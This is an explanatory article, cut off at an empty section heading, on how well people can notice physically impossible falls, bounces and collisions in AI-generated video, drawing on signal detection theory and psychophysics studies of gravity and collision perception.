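# Can people or AI models reliably notice physically impossible events in generated video?

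## What it means to notice an impossible event

Video generation models are AI systems that turn a written description, a still image or both into a short clip. Engineers also use some of them as *video world models*, which simulate a scene by generating video of what would happen next, for instance to train robots. Many generated clips now pass for camera footage at a glance, but they can still show things that could not happen. In one example from *Physion-Eval* (Zhang, Jing and colleagues, 2026), a piece of ice sprays water with no visible cause and then grows as it melts. An event that could not occur in the scene shown is a *physical violation*. A person or model that checks generated clips and decides whether anyone can rely on them is an *overseer*.

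Most current generators are diffusion models. In training, a program compresses recorded clips into a smaller numerical form and adds random noise, and the model learns to remove the noise. To make a new clip, the model starts from noise and removes it step by step, guided by the description or the opening image. This process uses no equations of motion. *Why Do Video Diffusion Models Violate Physics?* (2026) explains that any physics the model learns comes from regularities in the training clips. Even the best models often break physical laws. Zhang and colleagues suspect both the training target and the data. The target rewards a reconstruction that looks right, so a ball with perfect texture that lands two frames late is presumably penalized very little. The data, mostly internet video, contain many common motions and cinematic edits but few clear views of the interactions that would reveal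 a physical constraint.

*The Invisible Hand of Physics* (2026) reports that larger diffusion models still fail at basic mechanics outside the range of their training clips, and instead produce something close to the nearest training example. It also found that a video's physical plausibility can be read from a model's internal states even when the model's own output is implausible. The models may therefore encode physical plausibility, but nothing in their training forces their output to be plausible.

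### Fake, impossible and wrong

Someone watching the ice clip might be asking whether a model generated it, whether the event is physically possible, or whether the event is what would really have happened in that scene. These questions are easy to confuse, and their answers can differ.

A generated clip can be physically faultless, and genuine footage can look impossible. Zhang and colleagues give the example of a recording played backwards, so that water turns back into ice. Deepfake detectors typically look for statistical traces that a generator leaves in the image, so they could identify the origin of every clip correctly without assessing whether the events in it are physically possible.

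An event in a generated video can be physically possible but wrong for the scene. In *PhysicsLENS*, Milkey, Sagar and colleagues (2026) wrote 30 robot scenarios in which the text states a property that the opening frame does not show, such as an object's weight or a liquid's thickness. They ran the scenarios through four generators and had people rate the 119 usable clips on two four-point scales, one for plausible physics and one for how well the outcome fitted the stated property. In one scenario, the text describes the tea in an ordinary teapot as thick, like molasses. All four generators produced a plausible pour, but none showed the tea as thick.

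Raters found 47 of the 119 clips plausible, but 34 of those 47 did not follow the stated property. One generator, MAGI, produced 21 of those 34. Its robot often hardly moved, and a clip in which nothing happens does not violate any physical law. Without MAGI, half of the clips rated plausible (13 of 26) still did not follow the property. Of the 28 clips that did follow it, raters judged 15 implausible. In one of these, an extremely heavy tape dispenser stays put, as it should, but the robot's hand passes through it.

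A generated fall can be wrong for its scene without being physically impossible. Thozhiyoor, Tripathi and colleagues (2025), in *Objects in Generated Videos Are Slower Than They Appear*, gave generators an opening frame of a ball in mid-air at a known height *h*, tracked the generated fall, and computed the effective gravity from the fall time *t* as 2*h*/*t*². The averages for the unmodified models ranged from 0.38 to 2.27 m/s², compared with 9.81 m/s² on Earth. A ball could fall like that on the Moon or in slow-motion footage, but the motion is wrong for a scene on Earth at normal speed.

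Another test used two identical balls released at the same time from different heights in the same frame. The ratio of the squared fall times must equal the ratio of the heights (*t*₁²/*t*₂² = *h*₁/*h*₂), whatever the gravity, scale or playback speed. Clips from most of the models broke this rule.

### How much of an error reaches the eye

For an overseer, a further distinction matters at least as much: how much of the error is there to be seen.

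Some errors, such as the growing ice and the hand that passes through the tape dispenser, are plainly visible. A viewer can still miss them by looking at the wrong part of the frame.

*Sub-threshold errors* are present in the pixels but too small for observers to notice dependably. Suppose a generated ball falls with a gravity of 9.3 m/s² instead of 9.81. After a drop of two metres it lands about 0.017 seconds late, which is less than half a frame at 24 frames per second. At the moment when it should land, it is still about ten centimetres above the ground. A program that tracks the ball could detect this if it had the scale and the frame rate, but a person watching the clip once probably would not. The threshold varies with the viewer, the scene and whether the viewer may replay the clip slowly. *PHYPROBE* (2026), which presents an automatic scorer for generated video, draws on earlier perception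 research to describe human judgments of visual abnormalities as coarse and thresholded, meaning that people catch the salient ones and overlook the subtle ones. It argues that a checker should therefore grade how severe a violation is, since an object that drifts slightly off a surface is a milder failure than one that explodes in mid-air.

The molasses-like tea is different again, because the error isn't visible in the clip itself. The tea's thickness is a *hidden property*, one that nobody can read from the opening frame, and every frame of the pour would be fine for ordinary tea. Slow replay and sharper eyes won't help, because the pour is wrong only in light of a fact outside the clip. An overseer who knows that fact can easily see the error. The raters in *PhysicsLENS*, who knew how thick the tea was supposed to be, gave those pours the lowest score for following the property. The error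 is hard to notice when nobody has supplied the fact, as with the weight of a closed box that a robot is about to push.

### Scoring a reviewer

Suppose an overseer watches a mix of faulty and fault-free clips and marks each one "faulty" or "fine". The *hit rate* is the share of faulty clips that the overseer marks "faulty". The *false-alarm rate* is the share of fault-free clips that the overseer marks "faulty". The rest of the scoring is based on these two rates.

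Signal detection theory is the standard way to interpret viewers' judgments about whether clips are faulty. *Calculation of signal detection theory measures* (Stanislaw and Todorov, 1999) gives a compact account. Each clip gives the viewer some amount of evidence that something is off. Faulty clips give more on average, but the amounts vary, so the distributions for faulty and sound clips overlap. The viewer sets a cut-off, the *criterion*, and flags every clip whose evidence exceeds it. A viewer who lowers the criterion catches more faulty clips but also flags more sound ones. *Response bias* is this general readiness to say "faulty". *Sensitivity* is how well the two distributions separate, and it stays the same when the criterion shifts.

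The usual measure of sensitivity is *d-prime*, the distance between the averages of the two distributions in standard deviations:

d-prime = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

Here z converts a proportion into a position on the normal curve, so z(50%) is 0 and z(84%) is about 1. A d-prime of 0 means the viewer cannot tell the two kinds of clip apart.

Take a reviewer who flags 70% of faulty clips and 40% of sound ones.

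- *Youden's J* is the hit rate minus the false-alarm rate: 0.70 − 0.40 = 0.30. Zero means no discrimination and 1 is perfect.
- d-prime is 0.52 − (−0.25), or about 0.78.
- *AUC*, the area under the curve that plots hits against false alarms for every possible criterion, is about 0.71. It comes from dividing d-prime by √2 and converting the result back into a proportion. If the reviewer saw one faulty and one sound clip, the faulty one would seem worse about 71% of the time, where guessing would give 50%.

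A headline about this reviewer might be "catches 70% of fakes", which sounds respectable. (It also blurs fake with faulty.) But the hit rate alone fits almost any level of skill:

| Hit rate | False-alarm rate | Youden's J | d-prime | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 5% | 0.65 | 2.17 | 0.94 |
| 70% | 40% | 0.30 | 0.78 | 0.71 |
| 70% | 70% | 0 | 0 | 0.50 |

The reviewer in the bottom row could have flagged seven clips in ten without watching any of them. A test that contains only faulty clips cannot distinguish these three reviewers, so a proper test also includes sound ones. Zhang and colleagues showed viewers equal numbers of real clips and generated clips with known faults. They computed J as the share of real clips that viewers called realistic minus the share of generated clips that viewers called realistic, which is equivalent to the subtraction above.

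Stanislaw and Todorov point out that J, the hit rate minus the false-alarm rate, still mixes sensitivity with bias. A reviewer with a 70% hit rate and a 40% false-alarm rate, told to miss as little as possible, might lower the criterion until the hit rate reaches 95%. With sensitivity unchanged, the false-alarm rate would rise to about 81% and J would fall from 0.30 to 0.14. J is therefore a fair measure of how an overseer performs at one setting of the criterion.

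d-prime is not free of assumptions either. The formula takes it that evidence follows a normal curve for both kinds of clip, with the same spread. In tasks where people report whether something is present, the spread is often wider when it is. Miyoshi, Rahnev and Lau (2026), in *Correcting for unequal variance in signal detection models using response time*, reanalysed 11 sets of data on visual detection and found that ordinary d-prime came out 29 to 36% higher on average than measures that allow for unequal spread. The inflation was worst for people with strict criteria, so a cautious overseer can look more perceptive than a lenient one for no good reason. A single pair of rates cannot reveal the problem; that takes graded answers or response times. For the 70/40 reviewer, whose criterion sits near the middle, little hangs on it. If evidence from faulty clips varied one and a half times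 as much as evidence from sound ones, the AUC would be 0.72 instead of 0.71.

### Thresholds and how to find them

All of these scores depend on which errors the test contains. A reviewer could score almost perfectly on exploding cups and near zero on slightly slow falls. To describe an observer's ability more generally, researchers vary the size of one kind of error and plot how often the observer reports it. This plot, called the *psychometric function*, is usually an S-shaped curve that rises from close to the false-alarm rate for tiny errors to close to 100% for large ones.

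A *perceptual threshold* is a point on that curve, here the size of error that an observer notices half the time. Soranzo and Grassi (2014), in their paper on *PSYCHOACOUSTICS*, a software package for hearing tests, call the choice of point arbitrary. They note that 50% is a natural midpoint when people answer yes or no, while 75% is the midpoint when people must pick which of two stimuli contains the target, since guessing alone is right half the time. Comparing thresholds from differently designed experiments therefore requires some care.

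Measuring the whole curve can take hundreds of trials. A *staircase procedure* finds the threshold faster because the experimenter chooses each clip based on the observer's previous answer. In a hypothetical test with falling balls, the experimenter starts with gravity that is 40% too low and reduces the error by 5 percentage points each time the observer spots it. The observer spots the errors at 40, 35, 30 and 25% but misses the one at 20%, so the experimenter goes back up to 25%. The observer spots that error, and the experimenter reduces it again. Each change of direction is a *reversal*. After a set number of reversals, the experimenter averages the error sizes at which the later ones occurred. In this example, the average would settle between 20 and 25%.

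A procedure that moves one step down after each detection and one step up after each miss converges on the level detected 50% of the time. A common variant steps down only after two detections in a row. It converges on the level where the chance of two detections in a row is 50%, so the chance *p* of a single detection satisfies *p*² = ½, which gives *p* ≈ 70.7%.

A plain yes/no staircase has no check on false alarms, so an observer who always says "yes" would drive it to its lowest level and appear highly sensitive. Sensitivity can also be underestimated. In simulations reported in *Psychophysical measurements in children*, Witton, Talcott and Henning (2017) found that staircases that stop after too few reversals can overestimate the threshold, and that lapses of attention raise the estimate further. Their study concerned children, but adults who review clips for several hours also have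 lapses.

An observer catches half of the errors that are exactly at the threshold and still catches some that are smaller. To be caught 95% of the time, errors must be well above the threshold. How far above depends on how steeply the detection rate rises with error size.

### What "reliably" has to mean

Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024) argue in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* that human oversight works only if the overseer detects errors reliably, and they propose analysing that ability in terms of sensitivity and response bias. That seems right, but it leaves open how much sensitivity is enough, which depends heavily on how common errors are.

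If a set of 1,000 clips contains 50 faulty ones, the reviewer with 70% hits and 40% false alarms flags 35 of the faulty clips and 380 of the sound ones. Only about one flag in twelve is correct, and the reviewer misses 15 faulty clips. If half of the clips were faulty instead, most of the flags would be correct, but a third of the clips that the reviewer passed would be faulty. A far better reviewer, with 95% hits and 5% false alarms, has a d-prime of about 3.3. On the set with 50 faulty clips, even that reviewer raises one false alarm for every hit, but misses only two or three faulty clips. Whether that is good enough depends on how much harm a miss would do and whether anyone has time to recheck the flags. Stanislaw and Todorov describe a similar problem in radiology, where radiologists were told to go through all the images with a lenient criterion first and then re-examine the suspicious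 ones with a strict one.

The criterion also has to stay constant. Factory inspectors often catch fewer faulty items as a shift goes on, usually because their criterion drifts rather than because their sensitivity declines. A reviewer's rates from the first twenty minutes may be a poor guide to their rates in the fourth hour.

Anyone who claims that an overseer is reliable has to specify which errors the claim covers. An overseer may have an excellent d-prime for objects that vanish but a poor one for objects that fall 10% too slowly. If an error depends on a hidden property that nobody has disclosed, the overseer has no evidence to distinguish faulty clips from correct ones. Even a careful overseer will then flag both at the same rate, so d-prime is zero.

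## How well people see that something falls wrongly

Falling is a convenient test of what people can notice. A short formula gives the correct motion, everyone has watched things drop since infancy, and an experimenter can set the size of the error by changing the strength of gravity. But to spot the error, a viewer has to notice that an object speeds up at the wrong rate, and human vision is poor at judging acceleration.

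### A weak sense of acceleration

Mueller and Timney (2016), in *Visual Acceleration Perception for Simple and Complex Motion Patterns*, review research in which people could tell two steady speeds apart when they differed by about 4 to 7%. People needed a much larger difference to notice that a single object was speeding up or slowing down. In one experiment they cite, the initial and final speeds had to differ by at least 25%, and other experiments found higher thresholds.

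In one test, seven practised observers watched two fields of moving dots, each for three quarters of a second, and picked the one that was changing speed. The average speed was the same in both. Observers were right 75% of the time when the speed changed by about 40% for dots moving sideways, and by 25 to 30% for dots streaming towards or away from the centre. A common explanation is that the brain's motion areas contain cells tuned to particular speeds and directions, but apparently none that respond directly to acceleration.

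In *A visual bias for falling objects* (Phan, Jörges and colleagues, 2024), students watched a basketball move up, down, left or right across a simulated room four metres wide and high, and said whether it was accelerating or decelerating. A ball moving down needed more acceleration than a ball moving up to seem to travel at a steady speed. There was no such difference between left and right. The researchers suggest that after a lifetime of watching things speed up as they fall, people's vision discounts some of the acceleration. Expectation alone would have pushed the answers the other way. Many students found the task hard or paid little attention, so only 59 of the 182 people in one group, and 58 of the 158 in the other, gave answers consistent enough for the up–down comparison.

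The students were no worse at distinguishing accelerations for falling balls than for rising ones, so the bias alone doesn't make an overseer less sensitive. *The psychophysics of bouncing* (Vicovaro, Brunello and Parovel, 2023) summarizes earlier work in which viewers found objects that fell at constant speed about as natural as objects that accelerated correctly. The bias may help explain that result.

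### A one-metre drop

An object dropped from a height *h* under gravity *g* takes a time *t* = √(2*h*/*g*) to land. A 1 m drop on Earth takes 0.45 seconds. If a generated ball falls with only 60% of Earth's gravity, the same drop takes 0.58 seconds, which is about three frames longer at 24 frames per second.

The difference is only three frames, but the slow ball is also slower at every height on the way down. Speed after a fall of *h* is √(2*gh*), so the ball moves at √0.6, or 77%, of the correct speed. This 23% shortfall is several times the 4 to 7% difference that people can detect between steady speeds. Most viewers would probably see which ball was slow if a correct drop played alongside it. A speed difference of 4 to 7% corresponds to a gravity error of roughly 8 to 14%. That is a reasonable guess at the smallest error anyone could detect with a correct clip for comparison.

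Someone reviewing a generated clip normally has no correct clip to compare it with, so they have to judge it by how fast they think the object should fall. That depends on how big they take the scene to be. For example, a ball dropped from 1 m under 0.6 times Earth's gravity takes 0.58 seconds to land. If everything in the scene were 1.67 times larger (1 divided by 0.6), the ball would fall 1.67 m, which also takes 0.58 seconds under Earth's normal gravity. If the larger scene fills the same picture, the ball is at the same pixel in every frame and the two clips are identical.

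A lone ball on a plain background therefore cannot settle whether gravity is wrong, however carefully anyone watches it. It could also be an ordinary 1 m drop played back at 77% speed. What the viewer needs is something of known size, such as a door or a hand, and some reason to think that the footage runs in real time. (The two-ball test gets round the problem, but it relies on measurement.)

An object's real size can greatly affect how fast it should appear to fall on a screen. Intara and Gureckis, in *Estimating Intuitive Physical Parameters Using Markov Chain Monte Carlo with People*, give the example of a marble and a basketball. Both fall about 5 cm in the first tenth of a second, which is three times the marble's diameter but a fifth of the basketball's. If both appear the same size on the screen, the marble has to accelerate fifteen times as fast as the basketball to be correct.

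### Balls in rooms and balls on blank screens

People do fairly well when a scene supplies the scale. La Scaleia, Ceccarelli and colleagues (2020), in *Visuomotor Interactions and Perceptual Judgments in Virtual Reality*, put 16 people in front of a life-size virtual laboratory, where a ball rolled down a gentle slope and dropped off the end. The researchers varied gravity separately for the rolling and the falling. Participants tried to hit the ball with a handheld cylinder and then said whether its motion had looked natural.

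The table gives the median share of "natural" answers. The last two columns compare each faulty condition with the correct one, counting an "unnatural" answer as flagging a fault. The values of J are rough because they are calculated from medians.

| Gravity while rolling, then falling | Judged natural | Flagged | Youden's J |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earth, Earth | 83.3% | 16.7% | – |
| Half, half | 66.7% | 33.3% | 0.17 |
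| Earth, half | 58.3% | 41.7% | 0.25 |
| Earth, double | 41.7% | 58.3% | 0.42 |
| Double, double | 26.8% | 73.2% | 0.57 |

People accepted correct gravity clearly more often than any other condition. The second row matters more to an overseer, because halving gravity throughout is a large error and people flagged it only a third of the time, which puts it below the perceptual threshold. The design may have encouraged leniency, since only one trial in five showed correct gravity and anyone who expected an even split would have let some errors through. People also differed widely on this condition, with some accepting nearly every ball and others rejecting most of them.

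*Rolling Motion Along an Incline* (Ceccarelli, La Scaleia and colleagues, 2018) used a similar virtual room to test whether people know how steep a slope should be for a given motion. A solid ball that rolls without slipping accelerates at (5/7)*g* sin *θ*, where *θ* is the angle of the slope. Fifteen participants watched a ball roll and adjusted the slope until the motion looked natural. For balls whose acceleration matched slopes of 19°, 39° and 60°, the median choices were 20°, 38° and 47°.

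People came very close to the correct answer in the first two cases. In the third, they settled on a slope where the ball accelerated about 18% faster than it should have. Their answers were also biased toward the starting slope. When the correct answer was 60°, they stopped at about 42° if the slope started at 19°, and at about 54° if it started at 60°. They made 23 adjustments on average to reach these answers, whereas a reviewer sees one version of a clip and cannot adjust it.

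People do much worse on sparse displays. Ceccarelli and colleagues describe older experiments in which viewers preferred a sliding square that sped up briefly and then moved at a steady speed. In other experiments they describe, wheels rolling down a slope looked equally natural under very different laws of motion.

Vicovaro and colleagues found something similar with bouncing. Thirty students watched a black disc, 1 cm across, fall 8.5 cm down a grey screen and bounce. They classified each animation as a physical bounce, the movement of a living thing, or neither. Averaged over the other variations, they chose "physical bounce" 26% of the time at Earth gravity, 45% at a quarter of it and 52% at a sixteenth. No single animation at Earth gravity was classified as a physical bounce by a majority.

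People may seem to expect weak gravity only because they imagine the disc on the screen as something larger. A real 8.5 cm fall takes 0.13 seconds, but hardly anyone would think of the disc as an object 1 cm wide. At a sixteenth of Earth gravity, it moves exactly like a 16 cm ball falling from 1.36 m, which is an everyday sight. Vicovaro and colleagues acknowledge this ambiguity but doubt that it explains everything, because other studies found that people underestimate how fast things fall even with life-size objects.

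The same experiment tested whether viewers notice a bounce that gains energy. A real ball cannot rebound above the height it fell from without a push. When the disc bounced three times, students had a clear impression of a physical bounce only when it did not gain height, and a disc that rose higher each time tended to look alive. They were more tolerant of a single bounce. In the weakest gravity, most accepted a disc that rebounded to three times its starting height as physical, provided that it accelerated and decelerated smoothly. A short clip may not give viewers enough evidence to notice even a gross error.

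Intara and Gureckis tried to map the whole range of gravity that people find natural. Participants saw two animations of bouncing balls that differed only in gravity and chose the more natural one. Each new round paired the chosen animation with another whose gravity was similar but randomly selected. After many rounds, the values a participant keeps choosing approximate the range that looks right to that person.

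The method worked well for the direction of gravity, where the choices centred within about two degrees of straight down. For its strength, the median across 35 people was 14.5 m/s², about 1.5 times Earth's gravity, and 95% of the values lay between 4.2 and 36.1 m/s². The width of that range is more informative than the median, because the values vary widely when people have little preference between the animations. The researchers note that answers about strength were closer to chance than answers about direction.

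Participants then saw the same ball, at the same size in pixels, either in a gym or on a desk. Correct gravity on the screen was 2.9 times stronger for the small ball on the desk than for the ball in the gym. After an adjustment for how big each participant thought the ball was, the gravity they preferred was about 1.65 times stronger. They took the size of the scene into account, but not nearly enough.

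### Why bodies get less leeway than balls

People showed a similar tolerance with ordinary footage in *Perceiving Natural Speed in Natural Movies* (Kobayashi and Motoyoshi, 2019). Ten observers watched one-second excerpts from 22 films and found the fastest and slowest playback that still looked natural. For most films, they accepted changes of up to about a factor of two. Apparent acceleration changes with the square of playback speed, so at half speed everything falls as if gravity were a quarter of its normal strength.

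The acceptable range was much narrower only for a group of nine films that showed human movement or falling objects, including juggling, tennis and a somersault. It was not narrower for fountains, although their water also falls, perhaps because a slower stream can look like a thicker liquid.

People are also more sensitive to some errors in how an animated character moves through the air when the character looks more human. Reitsma, Andrews and Pollard (2008) found this in *Effect of Character Animacy and Preparatory Motion on Perceptual Magnitude of Errors* by applying the same errors to different characters.

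Yokosaka, Ujitoko and Kawabe (2024) ran the most detailed study of a body in flight, *Computational account for the naturalness perception of others' jumping motion*. They reduced recordings of people jumping to white dots, then varied the height and duration of each jump independently, from half to double the original, to make 81 versions of each. 32 people rated how natural the speed looked.

If someone jumps twice as high under the same gravity, the jump should last √2 (about 1.4) times as long. Ratings were highest for versions that kept to this relation, even when the jump was higher or lower than the one in the recording. The researchers then built a simple model of the viewer. It uses the take-off speed to predict how speed should change during the jump under a given gravity, then compares the prediction with the motion on the screen. Ratings fell as the mismatch in speed grew (correlation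 −0.89). Mismatches in height predicted the ratings less well (−0.58). Of the gravity values the researchers tried in the model, those close to Earth's gave the best fit.

That correlation shows that the order of the ratings, averaged over 32 people, follows physics. It does not show that one person watching one jump would judge it reliably, because the averages ran only from about 0.2 to 0.65 on a scale from 0 to 1. The results also fit a cruder strategy, in which viewers check only whether the jump lasts as long as its take-off speed implies, since both strategies make the same predictions for these jumps.

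*Discovery of Differences in the Brain's Perception of "Naturalness"* (2025), from the researchers' employer, NTT, draws the strong conclusion that people use an accurate model of gravity for bodies and a looser one for simple objects. That may be right, but scale could explain much of the contrast. Everyone knows roughly how tall a person is, so viewers can judge the size of a scene from even a figure made of dots, but not from a disc on a grey screen. Kobayashi and Motoyoshi offer another explanation, that the brain has mechanisms specifically for the movement of living bodies.

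Besides scale, what launches an object affects which errors people notice. In *Perceptual Evaluation of Motion Editing for Realistic Throwing Animations* (2019), viewers watched a virtual person throw a ball whose release speed the researchers had altered. Viewers were more tolerant of balls that left the hand too fast than too slowly, especially in underarm throws. When a ramp launched the ball instead, the pattern reversed.

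Why a visible body helps is still partly unexplained. Two results count against the obvious explanation that viewers see how hard the arm swings and expect the ball to match. Adjusting the throwing movement to suit the altered speed did not make the throws any more acceptable than altering the ball alone. Reitsma and colleagues found signs that seeing the preparation for a jump matters, but no evidence that a mismatch between preparation and flight made people more sensitive to errors in the most human-like character.

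### An internal model or rules of thumb

Psychologists disagree about how people make these judgments. Some think the brain has an internal model of gravity, a stored and roughly accurate expectation of how fast things fall. Others think people use rough rules, such as "falling things speed up" or "each bounce is lower than the last", which often agree with physics but don't include a specific value of *g*.

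The best evidence that people have an internal model of gravity comes from how they time their movements. In the virtual laboratory of La Scaleia and colleagues, participants swung on time when the ball fell under Earth gravity, almost 0.09 seconds early under half gravity, and about 0.05 seconds late under double. People would make these errors if they expected Earth gravity regardless of what the ball did on the slope. If every ball had fallen at 9.81 m/s², the average swing would have been within 0.02 seconds of perfect in all five conditions. A rule like "falling things speed up" could not produce timing this exact. Hiding the first part of the fall made no significant difference to the timing, so participants must have been predicting the fall rather than just reacting to it.

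The main evidence that people use rules of thumb comes from what they say when they only watch. They accept constant-speed falls as natural, and they accept an impossible bounce if there is only one. La Scaleia and colleagues also cite an experiment in which people compared the gravity of two arcing balls on a blank background. People noticed only large differences, and there was no sign that familiarity with Earth gravity helped them judge it more precisely than arbitrary accelerations.

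The *noisy Newton* account, a middle position, holds that people apply roughly correct physics to imprecise perceptions. It explains wide tolerances well, and it can explain why three bounces, which supply more evidence, are easier to judge than one. A consistent preference for slow falls is harder to explain, because noise alone should produce errors in both directions. Vicovaro and colleagues suggest that a slightly slowed event may look better because it is easier to see. But Intara and Gureckis found, if anything, a leaning towards fast falls, so it is not clear that people have a consistent preference.

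The evidence seems to favour an internal model that guides action well but informs conscious judgment only partly, mostly when a scene makes its scale clear. The choice among the three accounts makes little practical difference to an overseer, because they disagree largely about whether people's expectations centre on the right value. Whether people catch a faulty clip depends more on how far a fall can differ from that value before it looks wrong to them, and every experiment here suggests that it can differ a lot.

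People who only watch may also be at a disadvantage. Participants in the virtual laboratory were more likely to call a ball's motion natural when they had timed their swing well, even after the analysis controlled for gravity. Their success or failure apparently gave them a clue that people watching a video don't get.

### Slow errors and fast errors

People seem to notice motion that is too fast more easily than motion that is too slow. In the study by La Scaleia and colleagues, participants flagged doubled gravity more than twice as often as halved gravity, although the two errors are the same proportion. Reitsma and Pollard (2003), in *Perceptual Metrics for Character Animation*, added errors to animated human jumps and found that viewers detected added acceleration more easily than added deceleration. Viewers also detected errors in horizontal speed more easily than errors in vertical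 speed, which suggests that errors in falls are relatively hard to notice. In the study by Yokosaka and colleagues, high, quick jumps looked less natural than low, slow ones.

Another exception, besides the underarm throws, comes from an earlier experiment described by Vicovaro and colleagues, in which a sphere fell and bounced across a simulated landscape while gravity gradually changed. Viewers found it unnatural when gravity weakened but hardly minded when it grew stronger. Follow-up tests showed that people could tell growing gravity from normal gravity, but the growing gravity didn't look wrong to them. Being able to see that two clips differ therefore doesn't mean a viewer can tell which one is faulty, which is what an overseer needs to do.

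For single falls in a realistic setting, then, viewers probably tolerate a fall that is too slow more readily than one that is too fast, and current generators tend to make falls too slow. The average gravities that Thozhiyoor and colleagues measured in generated clips would stretch a 1 m drop to between 0.9 and 2.3 seconds, equivalent to slowing real footage by a factor of two to five. Observers in the film study tolerated a factor of two for most scenes but less for falling objects, so an attentive viewer who knows the scale has a fair chance of noticing even the smallest of these slowdowns.

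People become less likely to notice a wrong fall as generators improve. A model whose balls fell at 60% of Earth gravity would be much better than those averages but still badly wrong as a simulator. Its error would be smaller than halved gravity, which people in a life-size virtual room, with every cue to scale, failed to notice two times out of three.

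## How well people see faulty collisions and fluids

A collision gives viewers more to check than a fall, where they can judge little more than whether the object speeds up at the right rate. The colliding objects should touch, separate without a pause, and leave at speeds and in directions that fit how they arrived. Most measurements of how well people check these things come from computer graphics, where animators wanted to know how much error a game or film could contain without viewers noticing. The measurements are also relevant to overseers, who need to know which errors people are likely to miss.

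### Two balls and an altered collision

In *Observers' sensitivity to dynamic anomalies in collisions*, Kaiser and Proffitt (1987) showed observers simulated collisions in which a moving disc struck a stationary one. They altered some of the collisions by turning the discs' paths, changing both speeds in proportion, or making the second disc start too late or too early. They concluded that observers were competent at telling correct collisions from altered ones, with or without simulated friction.

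O'Sullivan, Dingliana and colleagues, in *Evaluating the visual fidelity of physically based animations*, used the same method with shaded three-dimensional balls and added spin errors. Fourteen or fifteen people took part in each block. A ball 4 cm across entered from the right of the screen and hit a stationary one off-centre. The researchers asked observers to imagine that the balls had equal mass and were in outer space, free of gravity and friction. After each collision, they pressed one button if it looked natural and another if it looked distorted.

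For each kind of error, some staircases began with a correct collision and others with an obvious error. The computer shuffled the staircases together so that observers could not guess what would come next. Each staircase stopped after eight reversals, and the threshold was the average of the last four.

Suppose a ball with velocity **v** hits a stationary ball of equal mass, and the two balls leave with velocities **a** and **b**. Conservation of momentum requires **v** = **a** + **b**. If the collision loses no energy, then also |**v**|² = |**a**|² + |**b**|². Squaring the first equation gives |**v**|² = |**a**|² + |**b**|² + 2**a**·**b**, so **a**·**b** must be zero. After an off-centre collision, the two paths are therefore always at right angles. Anyone could have found every change to that angle by tracing the paths and checking them with a set square.

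Observers judging by eye were far more forgiving. The table shows the errors they accepted half the time. The delay figure comes from O'Sullivan and colleagues, and the others come from a later list in *Fool Me Twice* (Yeh, Reinman and colleagues, 2009).

| Error | Accepted half the time |
|---|---|
| Speed after the collision | 40% too slow or 50% too fast |
| Direction after the collision | about 50° one way or 60° the other |
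| Rate of spin | about 3 turns per second too slow or 10 too fast |
| Gap between the objects at "contact" | 1 mm |
| Delay before the objects part | 60 milliseconds |

Observers accepted collisions half the time when the balls left 50% too fast, even though people can detect small differences between steady speeds. Kinetic energy grows with the square of speed, so these balls carried 2.25 times the correct energy.

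They also accepted speed-ups more readily than slow-downs, although the statistical evidence for this is borderline. We would expect the reverse from physics, since real collisions usually lose some energy and cannot gain any without a hidden source such as a spring. Reitsma and Pollard found the opposite pattern for human jumps, so an overseer can't assume that people are always better at noticing motion that is too fast.

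The single figure for direction covers both balls, but observers noticed errors in the struck ball's path much more easily than errors in the path of the ball that hit it. O'Sullivan and colleagues assume this is because viewers watch the struck ball.

Observers also accepted a widened angle between the paths more readily than a narrowed one. Kaiser and Proffitt had found that people tolerated downward errors in the struck disc's path, and suspected that people expected gravity to pull it down. But their moving disc always struck from above. When O'Sullivan and colleagues also had the ball strike from below, observers tolerated upward errors in those collisions, so people apparently prefer a wider angle rather than a downward path.

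To test spin, the researchers replaced the struck ball with a block or an object shaped like an L, a T or a plus sign. Observers complained about the difficulty of this task more than any other, and they accepted extra spin much more readily than missing spin. They were not clearly wrong to accept extra spin, because it would have been correct for an object of a different density, which observers could not see. By contrast, no choice of masses could have made the altered collisions between two balls correct.

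Observers accepted much larger gaps between the balls when the camera looked almost along the line of approach, so that one ball hid the gap. Kaiser and Proffitt's observers, who saw flat discs from directly above, had tolerated no early start.

A delay of 60 milliseconds is about one and a half frames at 24 frames per second. O'Sullivan and colleagues report that the incoming ball's speed had no significant effect on this threshold, but 14 of 15 observers tolerated a longer delay when the ball was slower. The effect is probably real, because a split this uneven would occur only about once in a thousand experiments if speed made no difference.

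### From a threshold to a curve

A threshold gives the chance of acceptance for only one size of error. To estimate the rest, O'Sullivan and colleagues fitted a bell-shaped curve to each threshold:

p(x) = exp(−x² / (2s²))

Here x is the size of the error, p(x) is the chance that a viewer accepts it, and s sets the width of the curve. Because p must equal ½ at the threshold T, s = T/√(ln 4), or about 0.85T. For delays, T is 60 milliseconds and s is about 51 milliseconds. The chance that a viewer accepts a delay of 30 milliseconds would then be exp(−900/5,194), or about 84%.

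The formula is easier to use when written as p(x) = 2^(−(x/T)²). An error of half the threshold gives 2^(−¼), which is again 0.84. An error of twice the threshold gives 2^(−4), or about 0.06.

In a clip at 24 frames per second, delays come in whole frames:

| Delay | Milliseconds | Accepted |
|---|---|---|
| 1 frame | 42 | 72% |
| 2 frames | 83 | 26% |
| 3 frames | 125 | 5% |

By this estimate, a viewer would usually miss a collision that is one frame late and usually catch one that is two frames late.

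The experiment determined only the midpoint of each curve, and the bell shape is an assumption. The formula also sets p(0) = 1, meaning that viewers never reject a correct collision, but people in the virtual laboratory of La Scaleia and colleagues called correct falls unnatural about one time in six. The curve therefore describes how acceptance declines from 100%, and an overseer's false-alarm rate has to be estimated from other data.

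Viewers may be more likely to notice a small timing error when a clip repeats it. If a clip contained ten collisions, each 30 milliseconds late, and viewers independently accepted each one with probability 0.84, they would accept all ten only about 17% of the time. But viewers may not judge collisions independently, and O'Sullivan and colleagues say they do not know how different errors interact.

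Their own example shows how much the choice matters. They animated two scenes in which bouncing balls veered towards chosen spots, and calculated an acceptance value for the direction of each bounce. The scenes averaged 0.89 and 0.88, but the worst single bounce scored 0.02 in the first and 0.35 in the second. If one absurd bounce is enough to make a clip look wrong, the first scene is much worse despite its similar average.

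### Errors at the edge of vision

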